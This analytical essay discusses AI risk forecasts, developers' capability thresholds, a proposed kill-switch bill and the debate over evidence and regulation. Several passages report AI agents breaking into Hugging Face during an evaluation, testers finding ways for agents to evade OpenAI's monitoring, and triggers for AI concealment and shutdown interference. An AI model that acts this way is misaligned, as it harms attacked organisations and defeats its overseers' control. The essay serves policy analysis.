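Barnett and colleagues complain that stories of AI doom are unfalsifiable. Forecasts address part of that complaint by attaching a probability to an event. Capability thresholds address another part. They are levels of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer promises to take further measures.

### Forecasting an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

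They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various ability levels. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory questions on which OpenAI's o3 beat most individual specialists, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose to 1.5%. Assuming the chance stayed the same each year, that would raise the ten-year risk from about 3% to about 14%. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

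Most survey participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts' figures fit together only if they thought an early pass unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that AI matches the top team by early 2026, the date the question assumed, and let *r* be the yearly risk if it does not. For a single consistent forecaster,

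0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can't be more than 20%. If *r* is 0.2%, *p* is about 8%. This is only a rough check, because the published figures are medians and the median person may differ from one question to the next. But it suggests that the 0.3% estimate depended partly on an expectation of slow progress, and that a forecaster who gave it should now revise it.

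That number need not be 1.5%. The experts were imagining a world in which AI passes the test early, where it would presumably also be better at many other things. They may also have thought the test a better sign of practical help than it is. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. People's conditional forecasts are open to the same doubt, because nobody can observe both what happens if the condition holds and what happens if it doesn't.

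The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise in which forecasts could be scored. Participants predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which models made no significant difference to novices. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the group's forecasts moved much closer together. But participants had also seen one another's answers and may have copied them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the new forecasts are right.

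The participants predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would double. This seems inconsistent with the earlier study, where forecasters associated a pass on a written test with a fivefold rise in risk. A laboratory trial is better evidence of practical help than a written test, so one would expect forecasters to predict the larger rise after the trial. The later forecasters may have already included the models' test results in their starting figure, or people may not be very consistent about probabilities this small. Either way, the 1.5% is best read as a sign that informed people thought the test result would matter, rather than as a measurement of the risk.

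The median expert in the original study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the law also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and if developers kept frontier models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Most of the risk the experts forecast therefore depended on fairly ordinary precautions not being taken. Keeping weights private is the precaution least likely to hold, since open-weight models are months behind the frontier.

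### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI who had made many of the predictions, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what those company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

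| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
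| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

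Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by December 2027. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at.

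The misses in the table are not fully independent, because one mistake about the trend would produce low forecasts for mathematics, programming and task length. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. The record is good evidence that people underestimated progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate it in the next. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for the trend at the end of 2025.

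### Why accuracy about abilities doesn't carry over to harm

The last row of the table matters most for anyone worried about catastrophe. Forecasters who greatly underestimated AI's capabilities were roughly right about its economic effects, because they expected most of the economy to carry on as usual. Habits, regulations, customers and physical work have slowed those effects. The obstacles to a biological attack are different, but they also lie outside the model. Someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly could still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many people want to cause an epidemic, or how many of them would get caught buying equipment.

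Forecasts of harm are also much harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results. New FrontierMath results come out every few months, so errors in forecasting them soon show up. But three years without a huge epidemic would barely help distinguish a forecast of 1.5% a year from one of 0.3%.

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in a report on rare events that people cannot rely on a predictive model without validating it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the panel's view that it is "simply not possible to validate" such models for rare events that have not occurred. But if rare disasters lie on a continuum with smaller and more frequent events, the panel thought people could model the frequent ones and extrapolate. On that assumption, JASON calculated about a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 within ten years, though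 it had reservations about the figure.

For AI, skill at forecasting small incidents may carry over to large ones better in cybersecurity than in biology. Small and large break-ins often use the same methods, so a forecaster who predicts this year's thefts well may know something about the worst of them. In biology, we can learn very little about an engineered virus from a poisoning with sedatives. Neither the experts' 1.5% estimate nor the claim that the risk is negligible is based on a long record of smaller events.

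### Predictions about a first attack

Some forecasters have tried to predict what the first disaster would look like instead of how likely it is. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, imagine that an attack has happened and work out which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and described two things that he thinks people can predict about it:

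1. The harm will come through one of the routes that companies and government institutes already test for, mainly biological, chemical and cyber attacks.
2. The attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

An attack through a route that nobody tests for would count against the first prediction. The second is harder to disprove, because after a disaster almost anyone would call the model's safeguards poor, given that they had failed. It can be tested only if somebody defines "poor" beforehand, for example as safeguards that outside testers could get round in less than a day. People could also disagree about how to count a model that a government steals from a careful developer and strips of its protections.

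These predictions concern how an attack would happen, so years without one cannot refute them, and they are not evidence that one is coming. Even if an attack fits them, a sceptic who always thought a badly protected model was the obvious choice for a terrorist would have little reason to change their mind about anything else. The predictions are most useful as a guide to what investigators should find out: which model the attackers used, whether they had its weights, and what its safeguards had stopped before.

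### How a threshold creates a duty

Some AI companies have stated in advance which capabilities would require stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers, nine of which use capability thresholds. To set a threshold, a developer identifies a way that serious harm could occur and specifies the level of ability that would make it much easier. The developer then tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the developer must protect the weights better against theft, add safeguards to the released product, or both. Nine of the policies also set conditions for withholding a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development, if the protections aren't ready.

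Developers first adopted these policies voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they set and assess any thresholds, and to comply with it. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The table paraphrases the versions that three developers had in force in December 2025.

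| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon and use it. A higher level covers substantial help to state programmes | High: meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
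| Cyber | An ability to monitor, with no fixed threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: discussed below | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A higher level covers a dramatic speed-up of progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or automates the work of a whole research team at similar cost |

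In biology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta worry about misuse by roughly the same people, but they would interpret a test result differently because they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta, in another of the policies METR compared, counts what a model would "uniquely enable", so its model could in principle stay below the threshold if a rival's model were equally helpful.

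None of the biology thresholds contains a number. Suppose a trial found that a model raised novices' success at a hard laboratory task from 1% to 2%. OpenAI would have to decide whether that help was "meaningful", and Anthropic would have to decide whether it was significant. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many people might try and how much harm they would do, the quantities forecasters know least about. The three companies could reach different conclusions from the same trial without breaking their commitments.

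Microsoft argues in its policy that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while methods of assessment are still developing. A fixed score goes out of date. If a developer had promised drastic measures once a model beat virologists on a quiz, it would have had to take them in early 2025, on evidence that now looks weak. xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely more on numerical benchmarks, so they face this problem. A reasonable compromise is to state the threshold in words and set the number for each test before running it. Anthropic did so for its virus-protocol trial, which let readers see that the result fell well short of the level Anthropic had called notable.

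### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber

OpenAI's general definition of Critical covers abilities that carry a real risk of opening a new kind of route to severe harm, one with "no ready precedent". Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

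The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came close on several of these points. They used previously unreported flaws, and nobody told them to attack the company or how to do it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", so it would seem to meet a threshold that requires "no ready precedent".

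The incident probably met the test of carrying out a novel attack from a high-level goal, if one accepts Hugging Face as a hardened target. Hugging Face was well defended in some ways and unusually exposed in others. About 700 agents took part in the attack, whereas the threshold refers to what a model can do. Finding and exploiting flaws at one company also does not establish that a model can do so across many critical systems. According to Pazzanese, agents built by four developers broke into hundreds of company and government systems during 2026, but some of the agents got in through weak passwords, so this is better evidence for "many" than for "hardened". A company that wanted to avoid the label could have used the threshold's wording to argue that it had not been met.

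OpenAI rated both of its next models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. AISI later reported that their success on its hardest simulated network supported the rating. That success is better evidence than the July attack in one respect, because AISI had hardened the network, but worse in another, because nobody was defending it.

A Critical rating does not bar release under the framework. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a Critical model it must also have such safeguards during development. The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to release both Astra models to the public with extra safeguards, which it did. Pazzanese also reports that in September the company announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. Whatever the pause covered, OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

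Critical adds a duty to have safeguards during development, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that its testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring system OpenAI used in July. When the testers started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all. OpenAI wrote the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is an improvement, but it followed an attack on another company. If OpenAI had concluded earlier that its research model was near the threshold, the framework would have given it a reason to monitor that model's training before July.

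OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, chose the rating and decided when it had reduced the risk enough. AISI's test independently supports the rating, but not the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, because AISI switched them off for the test.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers treat faster AI research as dangerous, even though it harms nobody directly, because it leaves less time to respond to other risks. If a new ability usually appears eight months after the first warning sign, and a company needs six months to prepare safeguards, the company has two months to spare. If progress becomes twice as fast, the ability appears after four months and the safeguards are two months late.

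On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

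Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported a month earlier that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

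AI can write most of a laboratory's code without making much difference to its progress. If a share *f* of the time that research takes goes on work that AI makes *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If coding takes up 30% of the time and AI makes it five times faster, research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.3. Researchers spend the rest of the time waiting for experiments, arguing about the results and deciding what to try next. AI could double the pace by saving time only if it sped up work that makes up more than half of the total. If most of the doubling is due to AI, METR's estimate therefore suggests that Anthropic's models help with much more than writing code. This calculation is crude, however, because it leaves out better ideas, which could raise the pace without saving any time.

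The two companies may differ, or they may just be using different measures. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, which suit models best, and progress at judging what matters could be slower. The estimate and Google DeepMind's index also come from different months and use different baselines, so they are not directly comparable.

Google DeepMind's position also became less clear. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements can both be true, because AI could be contributing a great deal while other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall rate unchanged. But it matters a lot which description is more accurate,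 because the company's threshold depends on whether progress is substantially faster than in the past.

Anthropic's threshold is met if a sufficient speed-up is observed or expected. On November 10, in an amendment to the securities filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

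There is a good argument for counting a company's expectations, because waiting until it has measured a dramatic acceleration leaves less time to respond and defeats much of the purpose of promising to act early. But while outsiders can ask for the data behind a measured doubling, they can't check a forecast about unreleased models, which depends on plans and results that only the company has seen. It is also unclear whether the company's interests favor reporting such an expectation. Meeting the threshold brings duties, but leaving a serious risk out of a securities filing can bring lawsuits, and a claim of rapidly accelerating progress may attract investors.

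METR's assessment only partly helps outsiders judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's summary of data they cannot see. METR, an outside reviewer with access to the data, had earlier concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Because METR saw more risk than the company had reported, its disagreement is a better reason to take the November estimate seriously than anything in the filing.

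Different baselines also make thresholds hard to compare. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured a dramatic speed-up against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. METR measured against 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster by most accounts. Doubling a faster pace is a larger change, so a reader who knows only that progress has "doubled" can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold that uses a different baseline.

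### When the line moves

All 12 policies that METR compared allow the company to change them. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework and OpenAI on the second. Revision is sensible when a developer learns that a test was too easy or a threat more remote than it had thought. But it also undoes the advantage of stating a threshold in advance, because a company can rewrite the threshold just as a model approaches it.

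OpenAI's earlier framework had a Medium level, which its o1-preview model reached because it could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats. The second version sets only High and Critical thresholds, so someone following the company's ratings could no longer tell when a model had reached the level below High, even though models still had the ability that level described. Medical researchers face the same temptation to change measures when a trial is going badly, and the usual remedy is to report results on both the original measure and the new one. Developers could likewise state, for a year after any change, what each new model's rating would have been under the old wording.

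### Triggers based on harm

A government can draw its line at harm instead of ability. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took this approach in a bill they introduced in the US Congress on July 23, 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down a model after any of four kinds of event:

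- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

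The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to report an event within 15 days of learning of it. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

Deaths and dollars are easier to count than "meaningful" assistance, and the government would not have to rely on a developer's own tests, but the order comes only after people have died. The figures are lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion that Casper uses to define a major event, so the government could still act before harm reached that scale. The money figure would be hard to apply to ordinary crime. If agents stole $10,000 from each of 10,000 small firms, the total would be $100 million, but investigators would first have to establish that one company's model was behind all of the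 thefts, and many victims might never know that AI was involved.

The triggers for concealment and for interfering with a shutdown don't require any damage, so they could give earlier warning. But all four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail). Without this exclusion, developers would stop looking for deception, because finding it in a test could get their model shut down. But the exclusion may also cover the best-known case so far, the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI told Roll Call "occurred during an internal evaluation". A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left its environment, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, it doesn't define "other structured testing". The printed draft is dated July 13, three days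 before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of a test in which agents attack an outside company.

Another critic, Frazier (2026), argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The government has already acted without a stated trigger. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to that model and to Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access until the department lifted the controls later that month. Even a loosely worded list of triggers would give companies and their customers a better idea of what to expect.

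A kill switch also works only on a model that its developer still controls. Casper thinks the first major attack may well involve an open-weight model, and no order to the developer could shut down the copies people had already downloaded.

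## How much evidence is enough to act

Anyone who sets the conditions for triggering a kill switch has to decide how strong the evidence must be. The more drastic the action, the stronger the evidence it requires. A person who finds a lump that is probably harmless is right to worry and to have a scan, but would be foolish to start chemotherapy on that evidence alone. Similarly, someone can have good reason to be concerned about a dangerous capability without yet having good reason to support a drastic measure against it. People who argue about AI in public often miss this distinction, and take concern as a demand for a ban or an objection to a ban as a denial of the danger.

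### A rule for weighing a measure

Cost-benefit analysis offers a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *H* its size, *s* the share of it that a measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's cost in the same units. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*.

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve a harm of 100 units. If the harm were certain, the measure would save 50 units, so it is worth taking once the probability of the harm exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. The table applies the same calculation to other invented measures against the same harm.

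| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers report incidents | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |
| Add safeguards to released models | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Delay every new model by a year | 20 | 60% | 33% |
| Ban the technology | 95 | 95% | 100%, so never |

The same test result can therefore be ample evidence for safeguards but far too little for a delay. The rule can also favour acting on a claim that is probably false. In the earlier example of a trial with novices, the observer was 39% confident after a positive result that the model helped with a dangerous task. If a model that helped had a one in ten chance of leading to the harm, and one that didn't had no chance, the probability of harm would be 3.9%, which is enough to justify the safeguards. After the written quiz alone, the probability would be about 0.7%.

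People who want a burdensome measure also have to show that less burdensome ones would not be enough. At a probability of 40%, the delay would prevent an expected 24 units of harm and impose a burden of 20. But if safeguards had already halved the harm, the delay would prevent only 12 units, which is less than the burden it would impose.

### Where people dispute the rule

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject this kind of calculation for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they point out that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules. Nobody has a similar record or model for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

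They are right about the estimates, but a government that refuses to estimate still has to choose. If it rejects the safeguards in the example, it is acting as if the probability were below 2%. A more modest way to use the rule is to calculate the break-even probability and check whether most estimates fall on the same side of it. Estimates from 5% to 50% differ tenfold, but all are above 2%, so everyone who holds them should support the safeguards. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of 2%, so the rule doesn't settle the question and the government should look for a cheaper option.

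Kapoor and Narayanan also object that the size of a policy's effect is uncertain, and that the policy could even increase the harm. The rule can allow for this by using the expected share of harm prevented. If a measure has a 70% chance of halving the harm and a 30% chance of increasing it by half, that share is 20%. For a harm of 100 units, a measure that costs 1 unit is then worth taking if the probability of the harm is above 5%. The threshold would be 2% if the measure were certain to halve the harm.

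There is good reason to act early when the harm would be irreversible and the safeguard would not, because a regulator can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but may not get another chance to add a necessary one. But this reasoning can justify almost any measure if the harm is large enough. If extinction counts as a million units of harm, a measure that does 1 unit of harm and halves the risk is worthwhile at any probability above 0.0002%, and nobody can reliably tell a probability that small from zero. Kapoor and Narayanan note that some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives, and that calculations with infinities tend to give absurd results. One sensible check is to ask whether a measure would still be worthwhile if the worst outcome were a large but familiar disaster, such as a pandemic.

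Restricting models can weaken defences. The security specialist Schneier (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the July attack, because both companies limit what those models will do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made such limits a condition of releasing the American models. Schneier wants the US government to say clearly that it will not ban models with advanced cyber capabilities, because defenders need them.

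The episode is strong evidence against applying the same limits to everyone. The limits hindered the victim, but they did nothing to stop the attackers because OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test. The episode is weaker evidence against limits with exceptions for defenders, if a company under attack can get approval within hours.

### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) doesn't recommend a policy, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

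In 2025, several AI companies faced a small version of this dilemma when they could not rule out from pre-release tests that their new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Active Site's later null result doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because the companies didn't have that result when they had to decide, the safeguards' drawbacks were small compared with the possible harm, and the safeguards could be removed later.

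Some preparations take too long to leave until the evidence is clear. *Radical Optionality* argues that societies should start building institutions able to govern a transformative technology before the technology exists, because building them will take years. If a testing institute takes three years to build, and clear evidence appears one year before the harm, a government that waits for the evidence will be two years late. The argument assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Many sceptics would dispute that, but a testing institute would also help to find out whether they are right.

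### Whether regulation should wait for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats evidence as indispensable but argues that waiting to meet a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Some harms, such as biased answers, are much easier to measure than slow damage to institutions, and unprecedented harms have left no record. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

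Those precedents show that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but they don't show that it is one here. Tobacco companies disputed a large body of research that linked smoking to cancer, and no comparable research links AI to human extinction. Some people asking for evidence about AI are academics with no product to protect. The argument about selective evidence is stronger, and events have since supported it. For months, nobody could cite Anthropic's earliest incident as evidence because the company hadn't noticed it.

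*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, argues that policy should follow evidence and also help to produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. The paper doesn't ask governments to do nothing until the evidence arrives.

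The two camps would support many of the same laws. Casper and his co-authors likewise propose that regulators begin with measures that help people identify and study risks, such as incident reporting and outside assessment. The case for these measures is strong even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 100 units of harm. Safeguards that cost 1 unit and halve the harm would save only half a unit on average, so they aren't worth adopting. But a test that costs 0.1 units and reveals for certain whether the harm is coming would be worth running. In the 1% of cases where it is coming, the government would adopt the safeguards and gain 49 units. The test is therefore worth 0.49 units on average, nearly five times its cost.

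Real tests are less conclusive, and the camps are more likely to disagree about what to do when the results are unclear. Casper's argument implies that a lack of evidence is not very reassuring when companies control most of the data. Someone who puts more weight on evidence would want a positive finding before supporting a burdensome restriction.

### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and question whether powerful models are the right thing to restrict. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades. In their view, its benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, which is a separate process from improving it and a slower one. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used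 it.

They also argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. A criminal trying to steal an employee's password and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email. Only the criminal's plan makes the email dangerous, and the request doesn't include that plan. The main defences, they say, should therefore be outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers, or, in biology, checks on people who order DNA and dangerous materials. These work whether or not attackers use AI. Limiting who can have powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and make society depend on one barrier, which fails as soon as somebody leaks a model's weights.

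Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They favour measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better tools for defenders.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and more observations settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can know in advance.

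In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had engaged with their view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted much of what they had written about jobs but thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

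1. It restricts people because of harm that somebody anticipates, not harm that has happened.
2. It burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses normal law-making, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary tests before release low on this scale and are far more critical of licences for new models. The Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 a month later arguably had all three features. A law requiring tests before release would not have the third.

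Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restrictions would not last. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, though even that took decades of diplomacy. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep capabilities scarce would have to impose ever stricter controls, so they ask advocates of restrictions to state where they would stop. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. The government later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

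### Objections to the normal-technology view

Slow adoption gives little protection against attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI tool, but a criminal can start using one the day it comes out. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up. Yet they list schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended, and describe the US federal government as bad at the coordination that resilience requires.

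The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that if resilience will take years and dangerous models are months away, a restriction that delays attackers by six months could be valuable, because defenders could use the time to fix the most serious flaws. They partly agree, since they accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. But a delay is worth much less if nobody uses it, and Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments find it easier to restrict a few companies than to fix thousands of neglected systems.

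Their category of speculative risk is also questionable. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the idea that people can set such risks apart and then give them low priority. The decision rule supports this objection, because a 2% chance of a harm counts the same whether the uncertainty comes from poor measurements or unpredictable events. But the source of the uncertainty matters for timing, because people can resolve the first kind with better measurements. They had seven years to do so with the asteroid. Waiting is reasonable only if the uncertainty is likely to be resolved before the harm occurs.

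The 2025 essay treats deployment as the main source of risk. The most damaging evidence against this view is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the model most of them ran on.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan have said since July

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

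They still regard the incidents as mainly a security problem, and think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they no longer consider the security problem routine. Known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, they write, but controlling more capable agents will require new research. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think there is enough evidence for urgent action on cyberattacks, although they aren't certain that AI will favour attackers over defenders. They therefore support acting before there is proof, at least where the measures strengthen defences.

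They say they correctly predicted that dangerous behaviour would develop gradually enough for people to notice it before it did serious harm. The agents in the July attack were bad at hiding their traces, which supports the prediction, whereas a well-hidden and very destructive first incident would have counted against it. But people can only count the incidents they notice. Astral Codex Ten asked in July how many similar incidents had already happened without anyone outside knowing, and Anthropic's later search found some.

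### Whether worried people count everything as confirmation

Critics often accuse people who fear AI of treating any result as support for their view, counting a successful attack as proof of the danger and a foiled one as a warning shot.

Anyone who calls the Hugging Face attack important evidence should be able to say how much the earlier absence of such attacks had reassured them. Suppose an observer gives a danger a 10% probability and thinks there is a 20% chance of a similar attack within a year. If an attack would raise the probability of the danger to 30%, a year without one has to lower it to 5%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 10%.

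The forecasters who lowered their estimates of a large outbreak after Active Site's null result pass this check. Much of the commentary on the July attack does less well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a viral account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but thought Patel's language was dangerously misleading.

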